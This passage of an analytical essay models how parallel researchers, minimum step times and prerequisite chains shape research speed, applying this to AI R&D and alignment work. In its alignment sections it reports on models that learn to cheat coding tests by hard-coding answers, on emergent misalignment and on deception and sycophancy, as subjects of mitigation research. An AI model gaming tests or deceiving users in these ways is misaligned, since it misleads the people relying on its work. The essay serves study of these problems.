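Going from ten researchers to a hundred saves eighteen years. Going from a hundred to a thousand saves less than two more years and uses another 18,000 researcher-years, unless the extra researchers can do other work while they wait. Returns start to fall sharply once the average search is shorter than the minimum step time, which happens when N exceeds 1/(hd), or ten researchers in this example.

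A chain of prerequisites therefore roughly sets the pace of research in a crowded field with slow steps, but not in a small field with fast ones. One has to know d, h and N to tell which kind a field is.

In Yudkowsky's examples, high-energy physicists wait for particle accelerators, and he thinks astronomers who worked twice as fast would mostly be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". Theoretical mathematicians are limited only by how fast they can think. He also observes that most laboratories close at night. If instruments were what limited them, they would run the instruments around the clock, so he concludes that most research is limited by researchers. This argument misses delays that continue when the staff go home, such as waiting for bacteria to grow or for a five-year drug trial to finish.

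More researchers and faster researchers also have different effects. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* compares an ordinary AI company with a hypothetical "SlowCorp" that has a fiftieth of the time and a fifth of the staff, but the same total computing power. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to get much less done should also expect a large gain from AI researchers who are both faster and more numerous than people. But the comparison changes time and staff together, so it doesn't separate their effects. In the model, having fewer researchers lengthens only the search, while having slower researchers also lengthens any part of d spent thinking or learning.

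If problems are getting harder, h falls from one step to the next. Ten researchers with an h of 2 percent need five years for a step. If h halves to 1 percent for the next step, the field needs twenty researchers to finish it in five years, and if h halves again, it needs forty for the step after that. The number of researchers keeps doubling while the pace stays the same, much as it did for computer chips. A crowded field in which every step takes a fixed five years would leave a very similar record. But halving the number of researchers would double the length of each step in the first field and make almost no difference in the second. Someone who concludes that the newer scientists are superfluous, because their numbers have grown while the pace of discovery has stayed steady, is assuming that the slowness comes from d.

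The institutional explanations also fit the model. If a field has to wait for its established researchers to retire, d may be thirty years, but a change in who controls jobs and journals could shorten it. If only a few exceptional researchers matter, N stays small however many people the field hires.

### What multiples reveal about search

Once somebody has made a discovery, N − 1 people are still looking for it, provided they haven't heard the news. The average gap before one of them succeeds is

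1/((N − 1)h)

years. With an h of 2 percent, that is about 5.6 years for ten researchers and half a year for a hundred. The average search, 1/(Nh), is nearly the same length. A typical gap is therefore a fair estimate of how much search time remains in a step, which is also the most that extra people could remove from it. If gaps average six months, even an infinite number of new researchers would bring each discovery forward by only about six months.

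The gap doesn't indicate the minimum step time d, because d delays everyone equally. In a field with six-month gaps, each step might take six months, in which case doubling the staff would double the field's speed, or five and a half years, in which case doubling the staff would make it only 5 percent faster. The gap also doesn't indicate how many steps remain. Saving six months per step would save two years over four steps and fifty years over a hundred.

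A single gap between independent discoveries is also very weak evidence about the average gap. Newton kept his calculus to himself, so Leibniz had a fair chance to find it independently, and he did about ten years later. From that gap alone, a 90 percent confidence interval for the average runs from about 3 years to nearly 200.

Most discoverers publish, and this creates a bigger difficulty. If news takes L years to spread, the chance that somebody duplicates a discovery before hearing of it is

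1 − e^(−(N − 1)hL)

When L is one year, somebody duplicates 16 percent of discoveries in a field of ten researchers and 86 percent in a field of a hundred. Every recorded gap is short, because a duplicate has to arrive within the year. The average gap is just under six months with ten researchers and about four months with a hundred, although the search takes ten times as long in the smaller field. Someone who had only a list of multiples could hardly tell the two fields apart, so the useful figure is the share of all discoveries that are duplicated.

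In Hill and Stein's data on protein structures, that share is about 2.5 percent during the few months when a structure is secret. If those months average four, the formula gives an (N − 1)h of about 0.076 a year and an average gap of about thirteen years. More researchers would therefore have brought a typical protein structure forward by years. The popular proteins that several teams raced to solve must have had much shorter gaps, and they would make up most of a list of multiples.

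Slow communication also produces multiples. With ten researchers, the chance of a duplicate is 1.5 percent if news takes a month to spread, but 30 percent if it takes two years. Stephen Cook in North America and Leonid Levin in the Soviet Union independently proved the theorem that underlies the modern study of P versus NP; Cook published in 1971 and Levin in 1973. The theorem shows that a fast method for one particular kind of logic puzzle would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. According to Wikipedia's *List of independent discoveries*, Levin did not know of Cook's result because communication was poor during the Cold War, and few people in the West knew of Levin's work until around 1978. With faster communication, the theorem might well have been discovered only once.

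Secrecy has the same effect, because a discoverer who spends five years checking an idea before telling anyone gives rivals five more years to find it. In the ten-person field, this raises the chance of a duplicate to about 59 percent. So a long minimum step time can itself produce multiples if that time passes between having an idea and publishing it.

Discoveries may also cluster because more people have started looking. *What makes a scientific fact ripe for discovery* lists earlier knowledge and tools among the possible causes of simultaneous discovery, along with how well researchers communicate, how new the field is and whether its membership has suddenly grown. Suppose that everything needed for an invention has existed for decades, but only two people are looking for it. If h is 2 percent, they will take 25 years on average. If a new market then attracts 98 more people, somebody will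 probably make the invention within a year, and somebody else will follow about six months later. A historian would see decades without the invention and then two inventions almost at once, just as if a missing prerequisite had arrived. The telephone may be an example, since two men invented it soon after telegraph companies began to want more capacity.

A historian who could count the people working on a problem might tell these explanations apart. A new prerequisite raises each researcher's chance of success from zero, whereas new demand raises the number of people trying without changing that chance. But hardly any records list the people who tried and failed.

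### When a lead passes down the chain

Suppose somebody makes a discovery a year before anyone else would have. If each later step requires only the one before it, every discovery in the chain can also come a year early. On these assumptions, losing the first discoverer delays the whole chain by exactly the time between that person's discovery and when the next person would have made it. This is why Merton's case for funding several teams is stronger for discoveries on which much later work depends.

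Most discoveries have more than one prerequisite, though. If C requires both A and B, work on C can start only once both have been found. Suppose A would have been found in 2031 and B in 2035. Finding A a year earlier, in 2030, doesn't help, because work on C still has to wait for B. If B were found in the middle of 2030 instead, finding A early would let work on C start half a year sooner.

The method of finding longitude from the moon's position shows how large this slack can be. Navigators needed accurate tables of the moon's motion and an instrument that could measure angles from a rolling deck. John Hadley in London and Thomas Godfrey in Philadelphia independently invented that instrument, the octant, around 1730. The German astronomer Tobias Mayer produced good enough tables only in the 1750s. The octant was useful at once for finding latitude, but although it was a prerequisite for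 the longitude method and two people invented it independently, it could have come twenty years later without delaying that method. Earlier tables would probably have brought the method sooner, which an earlier octant would not have done.

Even a large lead can disappear this way. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists detected them in 2015, using lasers and mirrors that nobody could have built for most of the intervening century. If general relativity had come twenty years later, physicists would probably have detected the waves at about the same time. A lead also disappears when nobody uses it. Mendel was 34 years ahead of his rediscoverers, and genetics gained almost nothing from his lead.

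People seldom know in advance which prerequisite will arrive last. Suppose C needs three discoveries, separate groups are looking for them, and each search takes five years on average. The last of the three will arrive after about 9.2 years on average. Each has a one-in-three chance of being the last, so making one of them a year earlier brings C forward by less than four months on average. Doubling the staff on one search reduces the average wait for C from 9.2 years to 7.9, while doubling the staff on all three reduces it to 4.6. Extra researchers therefore help much more if they can move to whatever is holding up the rest. Some work that looks like a prerequisite also turns out not to be one, as happened with Geometric Complexity Theory and VP ≠ VNP.

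### The ceiling on parallel research

Economists usually describe the returns to research with a different formula. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the version that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and δ is a researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower the more researchers duplicate or obstruct one another's work. A larger β means ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

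If λ is one half, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and ten thousand times as many make it a hundred times as fast. The returns diminish, but under this assumption technology could advance at any speed given enough researchers. Trammell objects to the assumption for this reason.

Assuming that λ is constant can lead to large errors. In the model of a chain with a minimum step time, the equivalent of λ is 1/(1 + Nhd), which falls from 0.5 for ten researchers to 0.09 for a hundred and 0.01 for a thousand. An economist who studied the ten-person field would correctly find a λ of 0.5, and would then predict that a thousand people could work ten times as fast. The thousand would actually finish in 20.2 years, compared with 40 for the ten, or about twice as fast.

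Trammell proposes that the effective amount of research is the smaller of two quantities: the raw supply of researchers and equipment, and what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let people divide a problem, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. An accurate factory simulator, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. When there are more researchers than this technology can support, the extra researchers add nothing.

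He sees two main limits on parallel research in AI. Experiments have serial depth, because each stage of training a model depends on the results of earlier stages, so more chips allow more experiments but don't make any of them finish sooner. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. They can't escape these limits by trying every possible model at once, because there would be 2^(10 trillion) of them even if each of a model's ten trillion adjustable numbers could only be 0 or 1.

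Trammell's main concern is what will happen when AI systems do AI research. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms, and progress might accelerate explosively. This depends partly on how fast the ceiling rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the ceiling never matters and the usual forecasts of an explosion still hold. If it improves more slowly, but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

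Ord reaches a related conclusion from what he calls the generation time, the time that AI systems take to produce better successors. This is close to the minimum step time, except that the improvements may shorten it. If every generation takes five years, progress can be very rapid but cannot become infinite at any finite date, however large each improvement is. If the generations take 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25 and so on, an unlimited number of them fit into ten years. Nobody expects that to happen literally, but the example shows why d should not be treated as a constant, since better tools can sometimes shorten it even though more people can't.

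### Experiments with AI agents

There is no historical experiment in which the same field worked on the same problem with ten people and then with a thousand. Trammell suggests running one with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same problem and the same amount of time, and see when additional agents began to duplicate work or get in one another's way. Fixing the time matters because a field that slows down over the years may have run into harder problems rather than a limit on parallel work.

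His example of a suitable problem is training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes a public contest to train this model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight processors. By April 2026, people had made many improvements, and AI agents had recently made four. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1 percent improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labor. This estimate helps compare people with AI systems, but it doesn't show whether ten people could have made ten such improvements in the same week.

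The experiment closest to Trammell's proposal so far uses a different problem. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents rebuild five large programs from scratch in six hours, without internet access or a manager to assign the work. The agents claimed tasks, shared their findings and merged their code. On average, the programs passed 19 percent of the tests when built by one agent, 21 percent with 8 agents, 27 percent with 32 and 29 percent with 128. For pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, the score rose from 34 percent with one agent to 51 percent with 128, but using eight times as many agents (1,024) raised it only to 55 percent.

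The times are more relevant to the model. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30 percent of the tests by the half-hour mark, 32 agents by one hour and 8 agents by an hour and a half, while a single agent took more than two hours. If the measurements were half an hour apart, these results fit both a formula with a minimum time, such as 25 + 330/N minutes for N agents, and one without, such as 200/√N minutes. With 1,024 agents, the first predicts about 25 minutes and the second about 6. Measurements half an hour apart can't distinguish between the two formulas, so they can't settle whether there is a ceiling. Rebuilding a known program is also easier to divide up than discovering something new.

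*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a curve to the performance of AI research agents as their number and working time increase. The curve has diminishing returns to both, but its formula guarantees a perfect score with enough agents, however little time they have. Because the formula rules out a ceiling on what adding agents can achieve in a fixed time, a good fit to small groups is not evidence that very large groups would avoid one.

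A test by SkyPilot, which makes software for running computing jobs, gives a rough idea of the minimum time a research task might take, however many processors are added. An AI agent with 16 processors improved the training of a small language model as much in about 8 hours as a simulated agent running one experiment at a time did in 72. The first agent could, for example, test six model sizes at once. If part of the 72 hours can't be divided among processors and the rest can be divided perfectly, a ninefold speedup from 16 processors implies that the indivisible part is about 3.7 hours. Adding more processors could then make the work at most about 19 times faster. This estimate extrapolates from one test by a company with an interest in the result, and the slower run was simulated.

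Agents that don't communicate reach diminishing returns quickly. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran about a hundred separate agents on each of 12 difficult tasks and kept the best result. The best of 50 agents achieved 81 to 100 percent of the improvement that the best of 100 achieved. Isolated researchers in the chain model have the same problem, since each must repeat steps that others have already taken. Agents in teams of ten, which shared notes on a forum, did better than the same total number of separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. But a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64 on all four tasks where the experimenters tried very large teams.

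In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, more than a thousand agents still did a little better than 128. The comparison is loose because the agents and tasks were different, but the system also divided and merged work in much more elaborate ways than a forum does. The result fits Trammell's view that the ceiling depends on parallelization technology.

Some of these results conflict with Yudkowsky's view that extra time is worth more than extra people. On one of their tasks, Wang and colleagues found that doubling an agent's working time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score by less than one point, from 52.0 to 52.7. Using the same 12 agent-hours to run two agents for six hours each raised it by about five points. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a whole budget and divided the same budget among four agents that couldn't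 see one another's work. The four did better on three of the four tasks and about equally well on the other, training a small language model. Even that result favors parallel work, because four agents working at once can use up a fixed budget in roughly a quarter of the time.

The single agents did poorly with extra time partly because they made smaller and smaller changes as their records of past attempts grew. When the experimenters deleted everything except the best solution and let a fresh agent continue from it, progress resumed. From one stalled position, a team of four agents that kept its records improved by another 1.4 percent, while a team that started without them improved by 9.2 percent at lower cost. This resembles Yudkowsky's suggestion that a science may have to wait for its old guard to retire. An observer who saw only the stalled agents might have wrongly concluded that no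 easy improvements remained, or that some prerequisite was missing.

The history of the NanoGPT contest could also provide a more direct test of whether its discoveries formed a chain. In the longer paper behind his report, Trammell suggests checking whether the improvements work separately. Suppose one change makes training 10 percent faster, another does the same, and together they make it 21 percent faster. Neither needs the other, so two people could have found them in the same week. If the second change does nothing until the first is in place, anyone who tested it earlier would have discarded it. Experimenters can rerun the old code with and without each change, which is impossible for the history of calculus. But the method would probably understate the serial depth, because an improvement that works alone may still have been inspired by an earlier one.

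## What multiple discoveries suggest for AI alignment research

Experimenters can check whether one NanoGPT improvement needed another, because all the code exists. Most of the work alignment will require hasn't been done yet, so people who want to know how much of it must be done in sequence have to argue from older sciences and toy examples. Nate Soares gave the best-known example in 2022, when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky cofounded.

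### Soares's 25-year blocks

Soares's example consists of four blocks of research that take 25 years each, plus 900 person-years of research that many people can divide among themselves. He imagines 1,800 people working on the divisible part for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job properly half the time. Four researchers can work on the blocks at the same time, but no block can be finished in less than 25 years.

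The project therefore takes 25 years. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives in 24 years instead of 26, researchers will have done all the divisible work and 24/25 of each block, or 996 of the 1,000 person-years, but they won't have finished any block. Soares calls the loss of those two years "a death sentence", because he expects catastrophe from an AGI that nobody knows how to align.

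In this example, 36 competent people could do the 900 person-years of divisible work in 25 years, so 40 people in all are enough to finish in that time. Adding more people would not speed up the work, and even 40,000 could not finish in 24 years.

Soares calls the long blocks serial, but none of the four needs another, so they don't form a prerequisite chain. If each block counts as one step, the serial depth is one, and the delay comes entirely from a minimum step time of 25 years. His argument therefore depends on why nobody can shorten a block, which he explains with a sequence. In his reading of history, technical fields often grow up around subtly wrong concepts. Only a new generation, trained on the flawed theory, replaces them, and the cycle may then begin again. He sees this pattern in mathematical analysis and quantum physics, among other fields. If alignment needs three such rounds,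 he doubts that any amount of talent could fit them into five years.

Some researchers speed up AI and defend this by saying that their work helps alignment even more. He concludes that they usually help with work that can be divided among many people, while leaving fewer years for alignment research, and years are much scarcer.

The historical evidence for 25-year blocks is thin. Soares cites general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry as work that required somebody to withdraw for years and rethink the basic concepts. But Einstein got from his first idea to the final equations in eight years, with important help from Grossmann, and no new generation had to grow up first. In the discussion of Soares's posts, one person estimated that demanding new fields take 30 to 40 years to mature and could think of none that anybody had sped up. This impression supports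 Soares, but nobody in the discussion counted what share of fields needed a new generation.

### Whether anyone argues from multiples

Soares uses simultaneous discovery to make two points about how replaceable AI developers are, neither of which is about how long alignment takes. He gives it as one reason humanity will have little time left once somebody comes close to building AGI, presumably because others would soon make the same advances if that developer held back. He also says mainstream AI research is less likely than unusual research to change the course of events, since somebody else would probably have had the same idea within months or years. Yudkowsky's case for serial depth rests on the overall pace of science, on Intel and on chess.

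The argument from multiple discoveries, through prerequisite chains, to the conclusion that alignment research is slow is therefore a reconstruction. Its parts come from Merton, Yudkowsky and Soares, none of whom put them together. The parts also fit together badly, because Soares's 25 years is a minimum time for a step, and in the chain model the gap between two discoverers doesn't depend on that minimum.

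### Researchers who don't stack

In another 2022 post, Soares argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that quadrupling a team of highly skilled researchers won't cut the time they need to about a quarter. He says each able newcomer sets off in a new direction. The research programs of Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, don't help each other, and Wentworth's arrival sped up neither. Assistants and a few like-minded partners might let a visionary researcher work twice as fast. Soares had tried several ways of getting leading researchers to pull in the same direction, and had failed. He compares this to Napoleon's failure to find other generals who shared his spark.

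This is hard to reconcile with the usual lesson of multiples. If Wallace could stand in for Darwin, and thirty other scientists for Kelvin, then losing one researcher only delays a discovery until someone else makes it, but nobody could stand in for Soares's visionaries. Both beliefs can make extra researchers look useless, but for opposite reasons. Someone who thinks researchers are replaceable expects a newcomer to find what a colleague was about to find anyway, while a believer in visionaries expects most newcomers to find nothing important and the rare exception to start on a different problem.

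If researchers are replaceable, it hardly matters who works on alignment, but if a few are irreplaceable, finding one more could be worth more than hiring a thousand others. Soares can consistently hold both views because he thinks mainstream AI researchers are replaceable, while conceptual alignment work depends on rare people. But in that case, the famous multiple discoveries are mostly evidence about the kind of research that worries him least.

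Soares illustrates his point with a toy example that he calls "crappy". Every visionary's approach would eventually succeed, but each takes 30 years, so adding visionaries doesn't bring the solution forward. Several people replied that research is less predictable than this. If each approach takes 30 years on average but has the same chance of success every year, the fastest of n approaches takes 30/n years on average, the same as if everyone had worked together. An approach with several unpredictable steps falls between these extremes. The table gives the average time until the first success for approaches that share no results.

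| Number of approaches | Same chance of success every year | Four such steps in a row | Exactly 30 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 10 | 3 years | 12 years | 30 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 5.6 years | 30 years |

So even researchers who never build on one another's work can save a lot of time, because one of them may get lucky. Soares's conclusion holds only if little of the 30 years is due to luck.

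Most approaches may also lead nowhere. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of working and takes 30 years if it does. Going from five approaches to twenty raises the chance that at least one works from 41 to 88 percent, but the solution still takes 30 years. In this case extra researchers save no time, but they are still very valuable if AGI is more than 30 years away.

The failure to stack may also result from the field's small size. One former academic guessed that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200 pairs of competent researchers share an outlook and get on well enough to make each other more productive. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, so the chance of at least one good match is 4 to 20 percent. A hundred researchers form 4,950 pairs, which should include 5 to 25 good matches. Even if the guess is off, the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of researchers,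 so Soares's failed attempts to build teams are weak evidence about what would happen in a much larger field.

Culture could also be part of the explanation. Academic journals usually force authors to build on existing work. People who write about alignment on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate took place, can invent their own formalism instead, and according to one participant they enjoy this more and get more credit for it. If so, better incentives would help. The same habit would also produce multiples, since people who don't read a literature tend to reinvent it. Those multiples would result from poor communication rather than from the prerequisites for a discovery being in place.

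### The case for working in parallel

One critic objected that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to divide among many people, as the rapid progress of technology in wartime suggests. A defender of Soares replied that the examples were theoretical because nobody yet knew, even in principle, what solving alignment would involve. Once somebody had found a workable framework, the defender said, a huge number of engineers could help fill it in.

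The two sides disagree more about what alignment is than about how research works. If it consists mostly of finding and fixing specific faults in systems that people can already experiment on, many small improvements can add up. One team can make a model less likely to flatter its users while another makes its lies easier to detect. Neither team has to wait for the other, and a company can use both results. But if today's methods all share an assumption that fails only in far more capable systems, even many such improvements may not be enough.

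Crash programs are tricky evidence because successes like the Apollo program come to mind more easily than failures. A participant in the debate listed several large efforts that never led to a usable product, including Project Pluto (an American attempt to build a nuclear-powered missile) and the X-33 space plane. Lists of successful crash programs, like lists of multiples, leave out everything that didn't work.

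Some people have suggested speeding up the work that Soares considers serial by giving a promising theorist on-call tutors in higher mathematics, or by hiring people to take care of everything else in the theorist's life. Another proposal is to set up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a good manager, on the assumption that 1 percent of them will succeed. At those odds, a hundred teams have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success, and a thousand teams are almost certain to. Funding that many teams would be expensive, and it would raise the chance of a success without shortening a step that really takes 25 years.

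Another reason to do the divisible work first is that experiments on existing AI systems may be the best guide to which theoretical problems deserve 25 years of thought. If researchers already knew which problems were necessary, they could start on them at once. Otherwise they might spend decades on the wrong ones, as complexity theorists may have done with Geometric Complexity Theory.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* measures the problem in person-years. It ranks alignment above the steam engine in difficulty and probably below the Apollo program, guesses that researchers have done 10 to 20 percent of the work, and proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate. If research effort grows exponentially, doubling the growth rate from now on would cut the remaining time by about a third. In Soares's example, faster growth would bring the completion date forward only if the divisible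 work was running late. Nobody can tell from a total of person-years which case is closer to the truth, because the total is the same whether or not some of the work comes in indivisible 25-year blocks.

### Inoculation prompting

In the discussion of stacking, someone from outside the field also suggested a way to test whether alignment has too few researchers or too many. In a crowded field, even very productive people routinely find that somebody else has already had their idea. The outsider guessed that alignment was not yet crowded. The chain model leads to the same test, because the share of results that other people duplicate indicates how much search time remains. Nobody has measured that share for alignment, but a few cases show what to look for.

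One simultaneous discovery in alignment research concerns the bad habits that language models learn from flawed training examples. If every sample solution to a programming exercise cheats by hard-coding the expected answer, the model learns to cheat. In October 2025 two groups published the same remedy on the same day. They added an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad habit. Because the instruction already accounts for the cheating, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior, and the model cheats much less once the instruction is removed.

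Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, focused on showing that a model can still learn the useful skill. They trained a small model only on programs that cheat, and with two of the four instructions they tried, it wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on answers in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English, though still often in capitals. They also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious in general.

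The two groups found the same method, and their versions are more alike than Newton's and Leibniz's versions of calculus. According to the joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, the groups learned of each other's work too late for a merger to make sense, so they agreed on a name and arranged to publish on the same day. The shared date therefore doesn't show how far apart in time they had the idea. Anthropic also describes the work as concurrent and credits Tan's group with the name.

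The two groups had also been in contact, as Tan and colleagues thank Samuel Marks, the last author of the other paper, for feedback and discussions. A third paper from the same month applied the idea to reinforcement learning, but it shares three authors with the paper by Wichers and colleagues, so it should not count as another independent discovery.

Both groups also knew of an earlier hint. The February 2025 paper that introduced emergent misalignment reported that training on insecure code did not make a model malicious if the prompts asked for such code for teaching purposes. Tan coauthored the paper, and Wichers and colleagues cite it. If the hint was the last prerequisite, both groups found the method within eight months of it. But the method requires only a language model that follows instructions and a way to train it further, and researchers had had both for several years. The hint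 probably made the idea easier to think of without being strictly necessary, much as knowledge of chromosomes helped Mendel's rediscoverers.

The case suggests that little search time remained once people were interested in the subject. Two groups had the idea at roughly the same time, so a hundred more researchers would probably have brought it forward by months, not years. The minimum step time must have been short too, since the experiments mostly involved retraining fairly small models. If most alignment research is like this, the field can advance quickly even when its steps have to come in order.

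The duplication had some value, as Merton would have expected. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction describing the model as malicious worked poorly when only half of the training examples were bad. In the discussion below the announcement, a member of the other team reported the opposite with an even mix of cheating and correct programs, and suggested follow-up experiments. A single merged team might not have run both versions, in which case nobody would have noticed the conflict.

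### Sparse autoencoders

The 2023 papers on sparse autoencoders were even less independent, although they look like another clear multiple. They addressed an old difficulty in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks: a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic proposed an explanation called superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature corresponds to a pattern across many neurons and only a few features are active at a time.

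A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those features. It turns a list of neuron activities x into a list of feature strengths c, which is usually longer, and then uses c to compute a reconstruction x̂ of the original activities. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

where the first term measures the error of the reconstruction, the second adds up the feature strengths, and α sets the balance between them. The second term pushes most of the strengths to zero, so that only a few features account for any one pattern of activity.

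In September 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) applied sparse autoencoders to small language models and found, for example, a feature that responds only to apostrophes. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published similar results the next month and wrote that others had investigated the approach independently.

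The two teams had nevertheless been in touch for some time, and their papers came out of one line of research. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a late 2022 report by the AI company Conjecture, started from Anthropic's work on superposition, and its authors thank Bricken for his comments. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a replication of part of that report, mentions that Bricken had also replicated it at Anthropic. Lee Sharkey, who cowrote the Conjecture report, then became an author of Cunningham's paper, whose acknowledgments include Adam Jermyn, one of Bricken's coauthors.

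This case might still be good evidence for prerequisites, since Conjecture had the method working on artificial data within months of the superposition paper. But superposition was not strictly a prerequisite. The mathematics comes from research on vision in the 1990s, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 paper that had used a similar method on a language model. The 2022 theory gave people a reason to look and an idea of what they might find, so it was more like the new demand for telegraph capacity than like the discovery of induction.

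Cunningham and colleagues could train one of their autoencoders in under an hour on a single processor, so running the experiments can't explain most of the year between the theory and the results on language models. Researchers must have spent much of that year trying things that didn't work and learning why, and more people can shorten that process.

### Logical induction

Logical induction, which a group at MIRI published in 2016, looks more like a singleton. It concerns how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Someone who has not calculated the trillionth decimal of pi might give a 10 percent chance that it is a 7, although the answer is already fixed. The group imagined a market in which each statement trades at a price between 0 and 1 and pays 1 if it turns out to be true. They defined the prices as good probabilities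 if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The group then showed how to compute such prices.

In the thread on unrivaled discoveries that Wentworth started, one commenter judged that nobody else had been close to this result. The commenter had first assumed it must be trivial or false, because a diagonal argument seems to rule out any such procedure. Yet the main ingredients date from the 1930s, when Bruno de Finetti connected probability with betting and the theory of computation began. If nothing later was necessary, the result could have been found about eighty years earlier. But the group also drew on more recent attempts by people in and around MIRI, including Christiano, and some of those may have been necessary.

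One commenter's opinion is weak evidence, and after 2016 nobody had a reason to look for the same result. A discovery that nobody else was close to may also be one that few other people wanted. If the commenter is right, the case supports the picture of researchers without close rivals given by Soares, who co-wrote the paper, but it does not support his view that extra researchers save little time.

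This is because a long gap usually means a long search, which extra people can shorten. More people would hardly have sped up a result like inoculation prompting, which two groups found at about the same time. Extra people would help most with the isolated conceptual results that Soares cares most about, if they had the right abilities.

Soares would answer that such people are extremely rare, so hiring hardly changes their number. He may be right, but then the obstacle is a shortage of talent rather than a minimum step time. Better training, a wider search for talent, or machines could relieve that shortage.

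### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable alignment failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best of the agents' methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

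For problems of this kind, AI can evidently do much of the searching. A company can run as many agents as its computers allow, so hiring no longer limits the number of researchers. Progress is still limited by the minimum time each step takes, which includes training a model with each proposed method and testing the result. This time is short for a small model but increases with model size. As the paper's title indicates, people had already characterized the failures, so the agents could measure whether an idea worked. In Soares's example, this work would be part of the 900 person-years. Even if agents finished all 900 tomorrow, his four blocks would still take 25 years.

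But AI researchers might also shorten the blocks. Soares argues that the blocks are long largely because progress needs a new generation of people with fresh minds. A company can train a new model in far less than a human generation, and when Tan, Zhou and colleagues deleted the records of stalled agents, the agents made progress again. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person could also do 25 years of pure thinking in two and a half years. The strange new code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture suggests that AI systems can invent concepts as well as apply them, though no program can check whether a theory of minds uses the right concepts, as one could check that proof.

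How much alignment research can be done in parallel therefore depends largely on how hard it is to recognize good research. Christiano argued in 2022, in a reply to Yudkowsky, that checking research is much easier than producing it in almost every field. If this is true of alignment, much of the work can be done in parallel, because people can have AI systems generate thousands of ideas at once and keep the good ones.

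*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well AI systems can do the judging by having models choose between two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Tossing a coin for each pair would do at least as well as that model about 4 percent of the time, and since it was the best of those tested, its lead over chance may be partly luck. Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, makes this more likely, because two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The human figure also shows that the experts' labels are far from obvious to other people, so checking conceptual research may be harder than Christiano's general rule suggests.

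Bad judgment wastes more time when mistakes take longer to discover. Suppose a project requires ten choices in a row, each between a right direction and a wrong one. If every mistake shows up after one attempt, a judge who is right 77 percent of the time needs about 12 attempts to finish, and a judge who is right 60 percent of the time needs 14. If mistakes stay hidden, the better judge has a 7 percent chance of getting all ten right, and the worse one has a 0.6 percent chance.

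Chen's agents worked on problems where mistakes show up quickly. In the conceptual work that Soares describes, researchers may need years to find out that a framework was wrong, and adding agents won't shorten that time unless somebody finds a faster test. Human experts will also have to read whatever the agents propose until models get better at judging it. The number of agents can grow much faster than the number of experts, so the experts' reading time could easily become the bottleneck, which would make additional human researchers with good judgment more valuable than they are now.
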